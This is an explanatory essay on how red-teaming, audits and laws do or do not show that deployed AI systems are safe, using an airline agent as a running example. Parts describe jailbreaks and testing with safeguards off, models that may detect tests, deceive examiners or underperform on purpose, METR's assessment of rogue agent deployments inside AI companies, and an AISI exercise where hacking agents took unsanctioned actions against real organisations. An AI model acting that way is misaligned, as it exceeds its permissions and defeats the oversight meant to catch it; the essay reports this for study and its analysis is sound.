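# Public, commissioned red-teaming of AI systems as evidence about deployed systems

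## What these engagements are and what they are asked to prove

Red-teaming means attacking a plan, an organisation or a technical system to find out how it fails before a real opponent does. Armed forces and computer-security teams have done it for decades. Companies that develop AI models now do it too, with their own staff or with outsiders, and they and some governments publish some of the results.

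A red-team engagement is a bounded exercise in which people or programs attack a particular system to find failures. The commissioner orders or sponsors the exercise and sets its terms, and may be the developer, a government body, a company that wants to buy the system, or a funder. In a public engagement, outsiders attack the system by invitation or for pay, and the results are made public. In a private audit, an outside party gets confidential access to the developer's information, and the public sees at most a summary.

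Suppose an airline puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent is a language model with access to the booking database, and the airline has given it written rules not to show anyone another passenger's booking or promise a refund that the fare conditions rule out. Safeguards are any measures that block or limit forbidden behaviour. Here, the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, a filter screens its replies, a human must approve large refunds, and the airline suspends the accounts of users who keep probing the agent. The governed system is the deployed agent together with its rules, safeguards, monitoring and staff. The production system is the exact version and configuration that customers use, with every safeguard running.

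The airline also needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. A refund fraudster with a script is a different problem from a stalker who wants one person's itinerary. An attack counts as a break when judges decide that it made the system violate its stated policy. An engagement, or part of one, has a clean result when nobody finds a break. The stakes are ordinary but real. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Air Canada had to answer in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its support chatbot.

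### From finding flaws to giving reassurance

The idea behind red-teaming goes back at least to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic church established the Devil's Advocate to look for flaws in the case for a proposed saint. The name "red team" dates from the Cold War, when the US military had some of its own forces play the Soviet side in war games. Computer security specialists then borrowed the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems with its permission.

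Companies also had to learn to tolerate strangers attacking their products. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, recounts this history at length. In the 1980s governments and the press portrayed hackers as criminals. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify on the need for stronger security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook had programmes that paid outsiders for the bugs they found.

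AI developers drew on both traditions. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022 OpenAI had experts attack its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic hired crowdworkers, told them to "make the AI behave badly" and let them judge what counted as harmful. But developers kept only part of security red-teaming, which examines people and procedures as well as technology. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models"; it was to tell clients that they needed a risk assessment. AI red-teaming today mostly means sending prompts to a finished system, by hand or by program, until it misbehaves.

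Red-teamers wanted to find flaws so that someone could fix them. Governments and companies soon began using red-teaming for transparency as well. In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would open their models to attack at DEF CON, the largest annual computer-security conference. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, described collaborative red-teaming in the United States as a public transparency measure in development. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that described AI red-teaming as organised testing for weaknesses, often done together with the developer. The order, since rescinded, told developers of models with serious national-security risks to share their red-team results. In Europe the AI Act, which the Council of the European Union (the member states' ministers) adopted in May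 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes both uses among its four reasons for inviting outside testers. The testers discover new risks (those working on GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice), stress-test safeguards, and bring expertise that the company lacks. They also provide an independent assessment, which strengthens trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. A developer could get the first three benefits without publishing anything, but the assessment can only strengthen trust among people who know about it.

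CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that when a developer announces it will red-team a model for safety, many people take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. The developer has announced only an attempt to measure how safe the model is.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People cite published red-team results in support of at least four claims. For the airline's agent they would run roughly as follows:

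1. An attacker can get the agent to reveal another passenger's booking.
2. Such failures are rarer than some stated rate, or cost an attacker more than some stated amount of time, money or skill.
3. The agent is safer than a rival airline's agent.
4. The agent is safe.

One documented break is enough to show that a failure is possible, without any statistics, provided the attackers worked on the right system and the judging was sound. For example, Friedler, Singh and colleagues report in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that more than a thousand submissions at DEF CON in August 2023 showed a model revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep hidden.

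Showing that a system fails does not always show that the failure does harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely measure what motivated people could have done with an ordinary web search. This objection matters a great deal for dangerous technical advice, but hardly at all for a leaked booking, where the leak itself is the harm.

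A claim about rates needs a denominator. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of some stated unit (attempts, sessions or attack goals) that ended in a break. The judges at DEF CON accepted about half of all submissions, but participants were trying to cause failures in 50-minute slots and chose what to submit, so this figure doesn't measure how often the systems fail in ordinary use. The airline needs a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often ordinary customers run into trouble. To estimate how often attackers succeed, it needs a record of both failed and successful attempts by people who resemble the attackers in its threat model.

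Measuring how hard a system is to break requires a record of how long capable people worked, and with what help, before the first break. It is sensible to count this effort by campaign, meaning one attacker's or team's whole connected effort, in which each attempt builds on the last. Someone who fails 200 times and then gets in has run one successful campaign, but counting each attempt separately would make the system look very strong. The first attack may also take much more effort than the next. For example, a universal jailbreak, which is a reusable attack that unlocks most forbidden requests in a whole risk area, might take weeks to find but no time to copy.

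A fair comparison of two systems requires the same attackers (or equally good ones), the same time, the same judges and the same instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the instructions alone. They took five real instruction texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An automated attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version against each of five target models, 22,500 in all, while the attack method and the judge stayed fixed.

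Attack success rates varied with the wording of the instructions. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced higher rates than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that explicitly defined the harm with fewer, which is perhaps the opposite of what an organiser would expect. The attackers were programs, so the size of the effect on human teams is unknown, and Feffer and colleagues consider it almost a foregone conclusion that there would be some effect, given how sensitive language models are to phrasing. Still, if rewriting the instructions can change the success rate for a single system, a difference between two systems attacked under different instructions could come from the instructions.

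The remaining claim, that the agent is safe, covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. No engagement can prove it alone. Friedler and colleagues say that red-teaming does not work when the commissioner wants a seal of approval, because it assesses a system only on the tests that somebody ran. At most, a clean result shifts the odds, by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is unsafe than if it is acceptable. If the attackers were so weak that they would have found nothing either way, the ratio is 1 and their clean result is no evidence, however many hours they spent.

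A commissioner can check for this with a positive control, a system known to be unsafe that the same people attack in the same way. CSET suggests that tests of a model's guardrails might always include an unguarded version, which could double as the control if it is known to misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems, but also that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. A team that fails to get through may therefore just have stopped early. The same document treats tests of this kind as material for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, which would also need other evidence.

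### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether AI red-teaming had become security theater, a display of precaution that calms people more than it protects them. They noted that Biden's order mentioned red-teaming eight times without settling who besides the developers should take part, what resources those people should have, or how to report and manage the risks found. To see what happened in practice, they gathered public accounts of six exercises (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and the assorted models at DEF CON) and surveyed 104 research papers.

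They found little agreement on scope. A few exercises had a specific target, such as national-security risks. More had attackers look for "harmful" behaviour in general, in the hope that a broad brief would produce a wide search. This did not always work, because some people with limited time kept returning to areas where bad output was easy to get, and areas that take more work may have gone untested.

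There was no standard for reporting. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one of those three led to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

No model was withheld in the six cases, but this is weak evidence against red-teaming. A developer that repairs a flaw may have good reason to release the model, and six cases, which Feffer and colleagues do not present as representative, cannot show how often an engagement changes a decision. The lack of reporting standards is the more serious finding, because readers have only the published results to rely on. Feffer and colleagues objected to using red-teaming as an answer to every concern a regulator might have, but they did not want to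 abolish it. In every case, it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They proposed a list of questions for organisers: which version of the model, with which guardrails, against which threat model, with what resources, and what would count as success.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, arguing that developers can adjust red-teaming to suit their own safety preferences and then invoke it whenever concern about generative AI arises. Disclosure was still mixed in 2026. In a review of 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues found that some publications gave the full instructions to attackers, some deliberately withheld them, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. They call results without their instructions "uninterpretable". That seems about right for a rate of successful breaks, but too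 strong for a single documented break, which is still a break whatever the attackers had read.

### The case for doing it in public

Researchers at Data & Society, an American research institute, share many of these doubts and conclude that outsiders should have a larger role in red-teaming. In an October 2023 policy brief, Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming works when the flaws are well defined, outside groups get full access, the organisers disclose what they find, the exercise is part of a wider assessment, and money and staff are committed to acting on the findings. A closed process loses the chance to build public trust. It also requires extra care to include people far enough removed from the system's development to spot unexpected failures.

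These aims can conflict, as they did at DEF CON. More than 2,200 people attacked eight models there, working on 21 challenges that the organisers had fixed in advance. Fixing the challenges made success easy to judge but ruled out the discovery of anything unforeseen, and some participants thought that an exercise restricted in this way was not red-teaming at all. An airline that commissions a public contest would face the same choice between a fixed list of forbidden outcomes, which gives countable results, and an open brief, which might reveal outcomes the airline had not thought to forbid.

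For their later report, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They base their case more on who gets to decide what counts as a failure than on evidence about systems, and they do not think a developer's staff should decide this alone. They also concede that public events so far have let people judge only existing systems, not help shape those still in development, and that part of the value lies in teaching participants how such systems go wrong.

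Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, make a more practical argument. Most people who can run expert evaluations at scale work for the AI laboratories, while the firms that build applications on the laboratories' models may simply trust that those models are safe. A public body could fill the gap by organising an exercise open to everyone. Their examples are three exercises from late 2024:

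- With the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 US residents to attack three language models in everyday roles, among them a meal planner that should not give harmful food advice and a travel adviser that should not make factual errors.
- A team drawn from the 30 best scorers then attacked office software in person at a security conference. Four model owners had submitted the targets.
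- In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence ran a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages.

The travel adviser is fairly similar to the airline's agent, and a large mixed crowd may well try things that specialists would not. *Reality Check* (2025) claims only that public red-teaming complements expert red-teaming by widening the range of risks tested. Kennedy and colleagues go further and say the approach can produce meaningful results and scale to many countries. They are partly judging their own work, since they include staff of Humane Intelligence and of the Singapore authority. Their short paper describes how the exercises ran but gives no counts of what the attackers broke.

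Publishing more would help most if a second team, given the same task, would find roughly the same things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, gives reason to doubt that it would. The report raises questions about how reliable and reproducible red-teaming is, and warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before deployment. Poor reproducibility weakens some of the four claims more than others. A break that nobody can repeat still shows that the failure was possible. But a success rate that changes with each new team is a weak basis for ranking two systems, and a weaker one for calling either of them safe.

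### The chain from result to deployed system

Suppose the airline now publishes a red-team result and a customer wants to know what it implies about the agent on the website. The step from one to the other is sound only if several things hold together:

- The attackers worked on the production system, or on something close enough to it that the differences do not matter.
- They had the skill, time and motive of the people in the threat model, and they actually tried.
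- The judges counted breaks by a rule that matches the airline's written policy, in a unit that readers can compare with other results.
- The airline draws from the count only a conclusion that the count can support.
- The party that paid did not decide which findings the public would see, or else readers can tell what it held back.
- Nobody has since changed the model, the rules or the safeguards in a way that makes the result out of date.

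## How a public engagement differs from a private audit

The airline could also get outside evidence about its agent without inviting strangers to attack it. It could hire one specialist firm, have the firm's staff sign confidentiality agreements, and show them the filter's rules, the logs of past conversations and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. A customer learns something different from this private audit than from a public engagement:

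| | Public engagement | Private audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually what an ordinary user has | Confidential, and may include internal documents, staff interviews and versions with the safeguards off |
| Unit examined | Usually one system or a few | One system in a short audit, the whole company in a thorough one |
| Number of examiners | Dozens to thousands | Usually one organisation, with subcontractors in longer audits |
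| Who can check the conclusion | Anyone who can reach the same version, if the organisers publish the attack | Only people with the same confidential access |
| Cost of a failure to the company | Bad publicity, and a flaw that others may copy before the company repairs it | Mostly the cost of the repair, if the company makes it before the report comes out |

These are tendencies, and some exercises combine features from both columns. A crowd brings variety, but the attackers at DEF CON had only 50 minutes at a time, whereas a small team can follow one lead for weeks. A company that expects headlines also has a reason to put forward its best-defended system, while one that expects a confidential conversation can be more candid about its other systems.

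### Access and missed failures

An examiner who finds nothing may have missed something, which would be a false negative. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators would produce fewer false negatives if developers gave them more access, which includes access to the model, information about it, and time.

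Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can see all of the internals and retrain the model.

When evaluators have only the commercial product, its guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, and query limits may leave too few samples for a statistically significant result. A version without refusals or filters removes the first problem. The model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell a refusal, or an apparently poor performance, from a real inability. Information about the developer's own tests helps them find those tests' blind spots. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, debug them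 and run them again, which also reduces false alarms. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step-change, or when the decision to release depends on the result. They accept that an evaluator with wider access could leak trade secrets or misuse a model without safeguards, and that supervising the work takes up the developer's staff time. They think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading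 rooms.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on a review of existing work and on expert discussions. It includes no estimate of how many more failures evaluators find at each level. It also concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do at worst, while the airline's customers want to know whether the production system will leak their bookings.

Someone who attacks the website and fails can't tell whether the model refused or the filter caught its reply. An auditor with enough access to switch the filter off can tell, and can warn the airline how bad things would get if the filter failed. But results with the filter off can be misleading about the deployed system, because customers only use the agent with the filter on, so the auditor still has to attack it that way too.

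### Swiss Post's e-voting test

Deep access does not have to be confidential. In 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal company, let people attack its e-voting system and read its source code. The attackers and the code readers reported very different findings.

The federal and cantonal authorities had asked for a public intrusion test before they would allow wider use of the system. The test ran from 25 February to 24 March and offered rewards to anyone who found a flaw. More than 3,000 people registered. They reported some minor faults, but nobody altered a vote or broke into the electronic ballot box.

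On 12 March, while the test was still running, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague published a serious flaw they had found by reading the code. The system shuffled the encrypted votes several times so that nobody could connect a vote with a voter. After each shuffle, the server had to supply a mathematical proof that it had not added, removed or changed any votes. The proof was sound only if nobody knew a certain relation between some of the numbers used in it, and the code did not ensure this. Whoever controlled the server could have learned the relation, changed votes and still produced a proof that passed every check. Later that month the researchers reported a related weakness in other proofs, including those behind the check that lets voters confirm that the system has recorded their vote correctly. Swiss Post then withdrew the system from May's national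 vote.

The results are consistent. The shuffling flaw was useful only to someone who already controlled a voting server, such as a corrupt insider, so thousands of people attacking over the internet had almost no chance of finding it. Their failure was some evidence that the system could keep outsiders out, but almost no evidence about whether it could stop a dishonest insider. Yet the proofs were included so that voters would not have to trust the people running the servers.

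A much smaller group with better access therefore found what the crowd had missed, and other cryptographers could check the finding because Swiss Post had made the code available. An AI developer can't easily copy this arrangement. Many developers treat their models' weights (the numbers that training produces) as their most valuable secret, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Researchers also can't yet read weights the way a cryptographer reads code. A developer who wants outsiders to examine a model's internals will usually have to choose a few people and require them to keep what they learn secret.

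### Why transparency might not be enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such an arrangement. It defines frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party rigorously verifies developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are based on deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

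By this definition, the airline would not get a frontier audit, because it builds on another company's model. But Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company like the airline would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying system.

They give several reasons why publishing more would not be enough. Developers have legitimate grounds to keep many of the relevant details secret, and most readers could not interpret those details anyway. What companies do publish seldom lets a reader work out the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more widely, or whether someone toned down or left out the bad findings. They also expect public information to become less useful over time:

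- Companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where public testing can't reach them.
- They may publish less about their safeguards, so as not to help criminals and hostile states get around them.
- As systems become more complicated, their final outputs will show less about how they work and how they might fail.
- More capable models may deceive their examiners, or do badly in tests on purpose.

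These are good reasons to let somebody outside the company see confidential material, but they don't yet give the public a reason to believe that person. Financial auditing has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in which the public thinks a passed audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors see their job as more limited. People could easily misread a clean red-team result in the same way.

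Their remedies include strict independence rules, accreditation, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or related products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and a market for audits would probably bring such organisations work.

The proposal also has auditors examine the company as a whole rather than a single product. Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the overall risk. A developer might run a well-guarded public product alongside an internal tool with far wider permissions, or protect the product but secure the weights so poorly that a thief could run the model without safeguards. The airline could make the same mistake by relying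 on a public contest. The contest might show that the website agent keeps bookings private, but call-centre staff might use the same model, with fewer restrictions, to search every passenger's record.

A broad audit leaves less time for attacking the agent, though, because auditors spend weeks reading minutes and interviewing managers. Brundage and colleagues want audits to do both. They conclude from penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their computer systems, that active attack often reveals more about security than a checklist does, so they want adversarial testing at the core of any audit that deals with misuse or security. A private audit can therefore include a red-team engagement, but outsiders may learn little about how it went.

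### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary enormously in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much an auditor was able to check. Each level allows the auditor to rule out more than the one before:

- **AAL-1, limited assurance.** A small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It can query several versions, switch some safeguards on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. It can rule out glaring problems, such as dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and basic failures of the safeguards. It takes most of the company's statements on trust, so it can't rule out concealment, capabilities that only skilled questioners would draw out, or a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do.
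- **AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Over several months at least, the auditors get some access to the model's internals, interview staff in different departments, rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and verify that the model they examined is the one in use. They can rule out negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas they sampled. Problems elsewhere, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud could still escape them.
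- **AAL-3, high assurance.** The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to the models, and can examine any system or decision. This is enough to rule out most concealment and any large training run the company has not disclosed. The auditors still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works, and that at least one of them is honest and competent.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance.** Several independent teams monitor the company continuously, using tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice. The aim is to rule out deliberate deception by a company with ample resources, to a standard that rival states might accept in a treaty. Entirely new methods of evasion, and unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography, would remain possible.

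Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-4 infeasible. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

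Public engagements don't fit on this ladder. A large contest has none of the inside information that even AAL-1 provides, but it might be better at finding behaviour that takes unusual skill or persistence to bring out, which an AAL-1 team is likely to miss. The example conclusion for AAL-1 begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". A clean result like this, from a small team in a short time, needs the same caution as one from a crowd.

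### Three jobs for an outside assessor

A developer's announcement that outside experts assessed its model can refer to quite different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three purposes in its report on third-party assessments.

The first is confirmation, in which the assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure what they should, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. Suppose a developer tests its model on biology questions and concludes that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A reviewer would ask whether the questions cover the steps that hold weapon-makers back or only general microbiology.

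In a robustness assessment, assessors test the same safety claim with methods they choose themselves, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, outsiders supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of classified subjects or extra testers during a busy period.

Public red-team engagements almost always count as robustness assessments. A crowd can do little to confirm a developer's results, because rerunning the tests properly requires a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules. Developers seldom publish all of that, and the Forum's report says even invited assessors often find these conditions hard to achieve.

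The report also describes weaknesses in reviewing documents. Documents record how people meant a system to work, which may not be how it behaves under stress. Reviewers who never touch the system also can't match a dedicated attack exercise at finding new ways past its safeguards. For example, the airline's auditor might read a flawless refund policy and never notice that the agent ignores it in Portuguese conversations.

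Supplementation gives customers the least reassurance of the three. Specialists who design a test for the developer may do excellent work, but that work becomes part of the developer's own assessment, which someone else would still have to check. A customer who reads only that "external experts were involved" can't tell which kind of work they did. The Forum describes what its members do or have considered doing, and notes that there are no prescribed standards yet.

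### A private assessment with a public report

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried a mixed form. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers what the AI agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might do inside those companies, in particular whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission.

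Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. It also supplied confidential information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests of public models, published documents, and the findings of a separate red-team exercise inside Anthropic. It sorted the evidence by whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards.

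METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

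The exercise was like a private audit in its access and company-wide scope. Unlike most private audits, it gave the public a conclusion that the companies had no right to approve, although they could redact their own information or quietly drop out beforehand. Outsiders can check the parts of the argument that rest on public models and published research, but they have to rely on METR for the rest.

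METR's public report supports fewer conclusions than its access might suggest. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so nobody can use the report to decide which of them is safest. It also covers agents working inside AI companies, so a bank or an airline can't use it to predict how the public version of the same model will behave with customers. But no public contest could have produced evidence about those internal agents, because outsiders can't reach them.

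### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have started to require outside scrutiny or to regulate the people who offer it, but the main laws so far do not require a public red-team engagement. These laws deal with testing, auditing and auditors separately.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a red team. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since August 2025. It falls on the model's developer, so the airline would not acquire it merely by putting an agent on its website. The article does not require outsiders to do the testing or the developer to publish the results.

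A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does say that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access. As Charnock and colleagues point out, this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and the code does not specify what each would involve. They believe their three access levels match these three phrases, but their reading does not bind the regulator.

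Illinois will require some AI developers to hire independent auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and is the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The act applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

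Under the Illinois act, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the work, but the company can require it to be read on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A failed audit could therefore have consequences for the company beyond having to fix the problem privately.

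The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which mostly means whether it has written, published and followed a suitable safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but the audit itself doesn't have to include any attack. A company could pass by faithfully following a framework that sets a low standard. The act is also concerned with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, rather than much smaller harms such as leaked bookings.

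TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would be asking private firms for "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards, as reported in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet has a point about standards, because the act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and the Frontier Model Forum's report suggests that these are still being developed for AI safety. But an auditor can at least check a company's conduct against something definite when the company has its own written framework.

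Under a law enacted on 9 September 2026, California must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final summary mentions a ban only while they are taking part in the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period from AAL-2 upwards, so California's rule seems weaker than they recommend.

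The registry does not require anyone to commission an audit. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she saw the framework as a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. For now, an airline in California can choose a private audit, a public contest, both or neither.

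## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

If the airline commissions a public contest, it probably won't let contestants attack the agent on its live website. They might see real passengers' bookings, and staff could not easily tell their messages from those of customers with real problems. The organisers are more likely to build a copy of the agent, connect it to an invented booking database and promise not to suspend anyone's account. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that contestants attack a system that differs from the one customers use.

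Some differences produce more breaks than the same people would achieve against the production system. Others produce fewer, and several can do either:

| How the test differs from production | Breaks in the test, compared with production |
|---|---|
| The model is an earlier version | Too many if the developer has since repaired flaws, too few if an update has added some |
| Some safeguards are off | Too many |
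| Tools and data are simulated | Either: an invented database may lack the messy records that confuse the agent, or may have openings that the real one lacks |
| There are no account bans, live monitoring or staff to step in | Too many, because attackers can keep trying and nobody interrupts them |
| Attackers know they are in a test | Usually too many, because they risk nothing by trying |
| The model has different written instructions | Either, depending on which set is stricter |
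| The inputs are unlike what users type | Either |
| The model detects the test | Too few if it becomes more careful, too many if it treats the situation as unreal |

If the test was easier for attackers than the real website, a clean result is more reassuring than it looks, because the attackers failed even with an advantage. A break is less alarming, because a filter or an account suspension might have stopped it on the real website. The reverse is true if the test was harder for attackers.

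### Testing with the safeguards off

Outside testers often ask a developer to turn off some safeguards to find out how much harm the system could do if those safeguards failed. If an airline's agent reveals bookings in 40 of 100 attacks with its filter off, the airline should probably take the agent offline whenever the filter is down.

Developers do the same in their own tests. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI explains that it runs its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough. It also warns that its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) measure only one layer of protection. It adds that the product is much harder to break because of classifiers, separate programs that recognise forbidden requests or actions so that the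 system can block them.

A test of the model alone can't supply a break rate for the product. An attack on the product succeeds only if the model misbehaves and the other safeguards miss it, so the rate is roughly

*share of attacks on which the model misbehaves × share of those cases that the safeguards miss*

If the airline's model fails in 40% of attacks, customers' bookings leak in 2% of attacks when the filter misses 5% of those failures and in 20% when it misses half. Testers who turn the filter off measure only the model's failure rate. They also can't take the filter's miss rate from another system, because a filter that catches one model's obvious failures may miss another's subtle ones.

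OpenAI tested several models in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, and counted how often they did something harmful that nobody had asked for, such as making an unauthorised payment. It ran the tests with and without a written policy on when the model should stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Applying Sol's proportional reduction to Astra would have predicted a rate of about 1.4%, less than half the measured rate. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so even the figures with the policy are not rates for ordinary office work.

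Testers can also attack a product as it is sold. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. The team found two weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but it then got past those too. The complete attack worked about half the time. If the protections had been off, the team could have found the weaknesses without learning whether they mattered to users.

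### What the UK's AI Security Institute tested in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models by arrangement with their developers. In two 2026 exercises, AISI gave AI agents a hacking task, with no human attacker involved, and checked whether they stayed within its limits. Both exercises produced striking numbers on agents that exceeded those limits.

In the first exercise, in July, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions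 directed at real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, so it's tempting to conclude that they exceed their permission about 21% and 3% of the time. There are several reasons not to:

- The public versions of these models have their safeguards on, and AISI says that its conditions do not reflect how developers release them.
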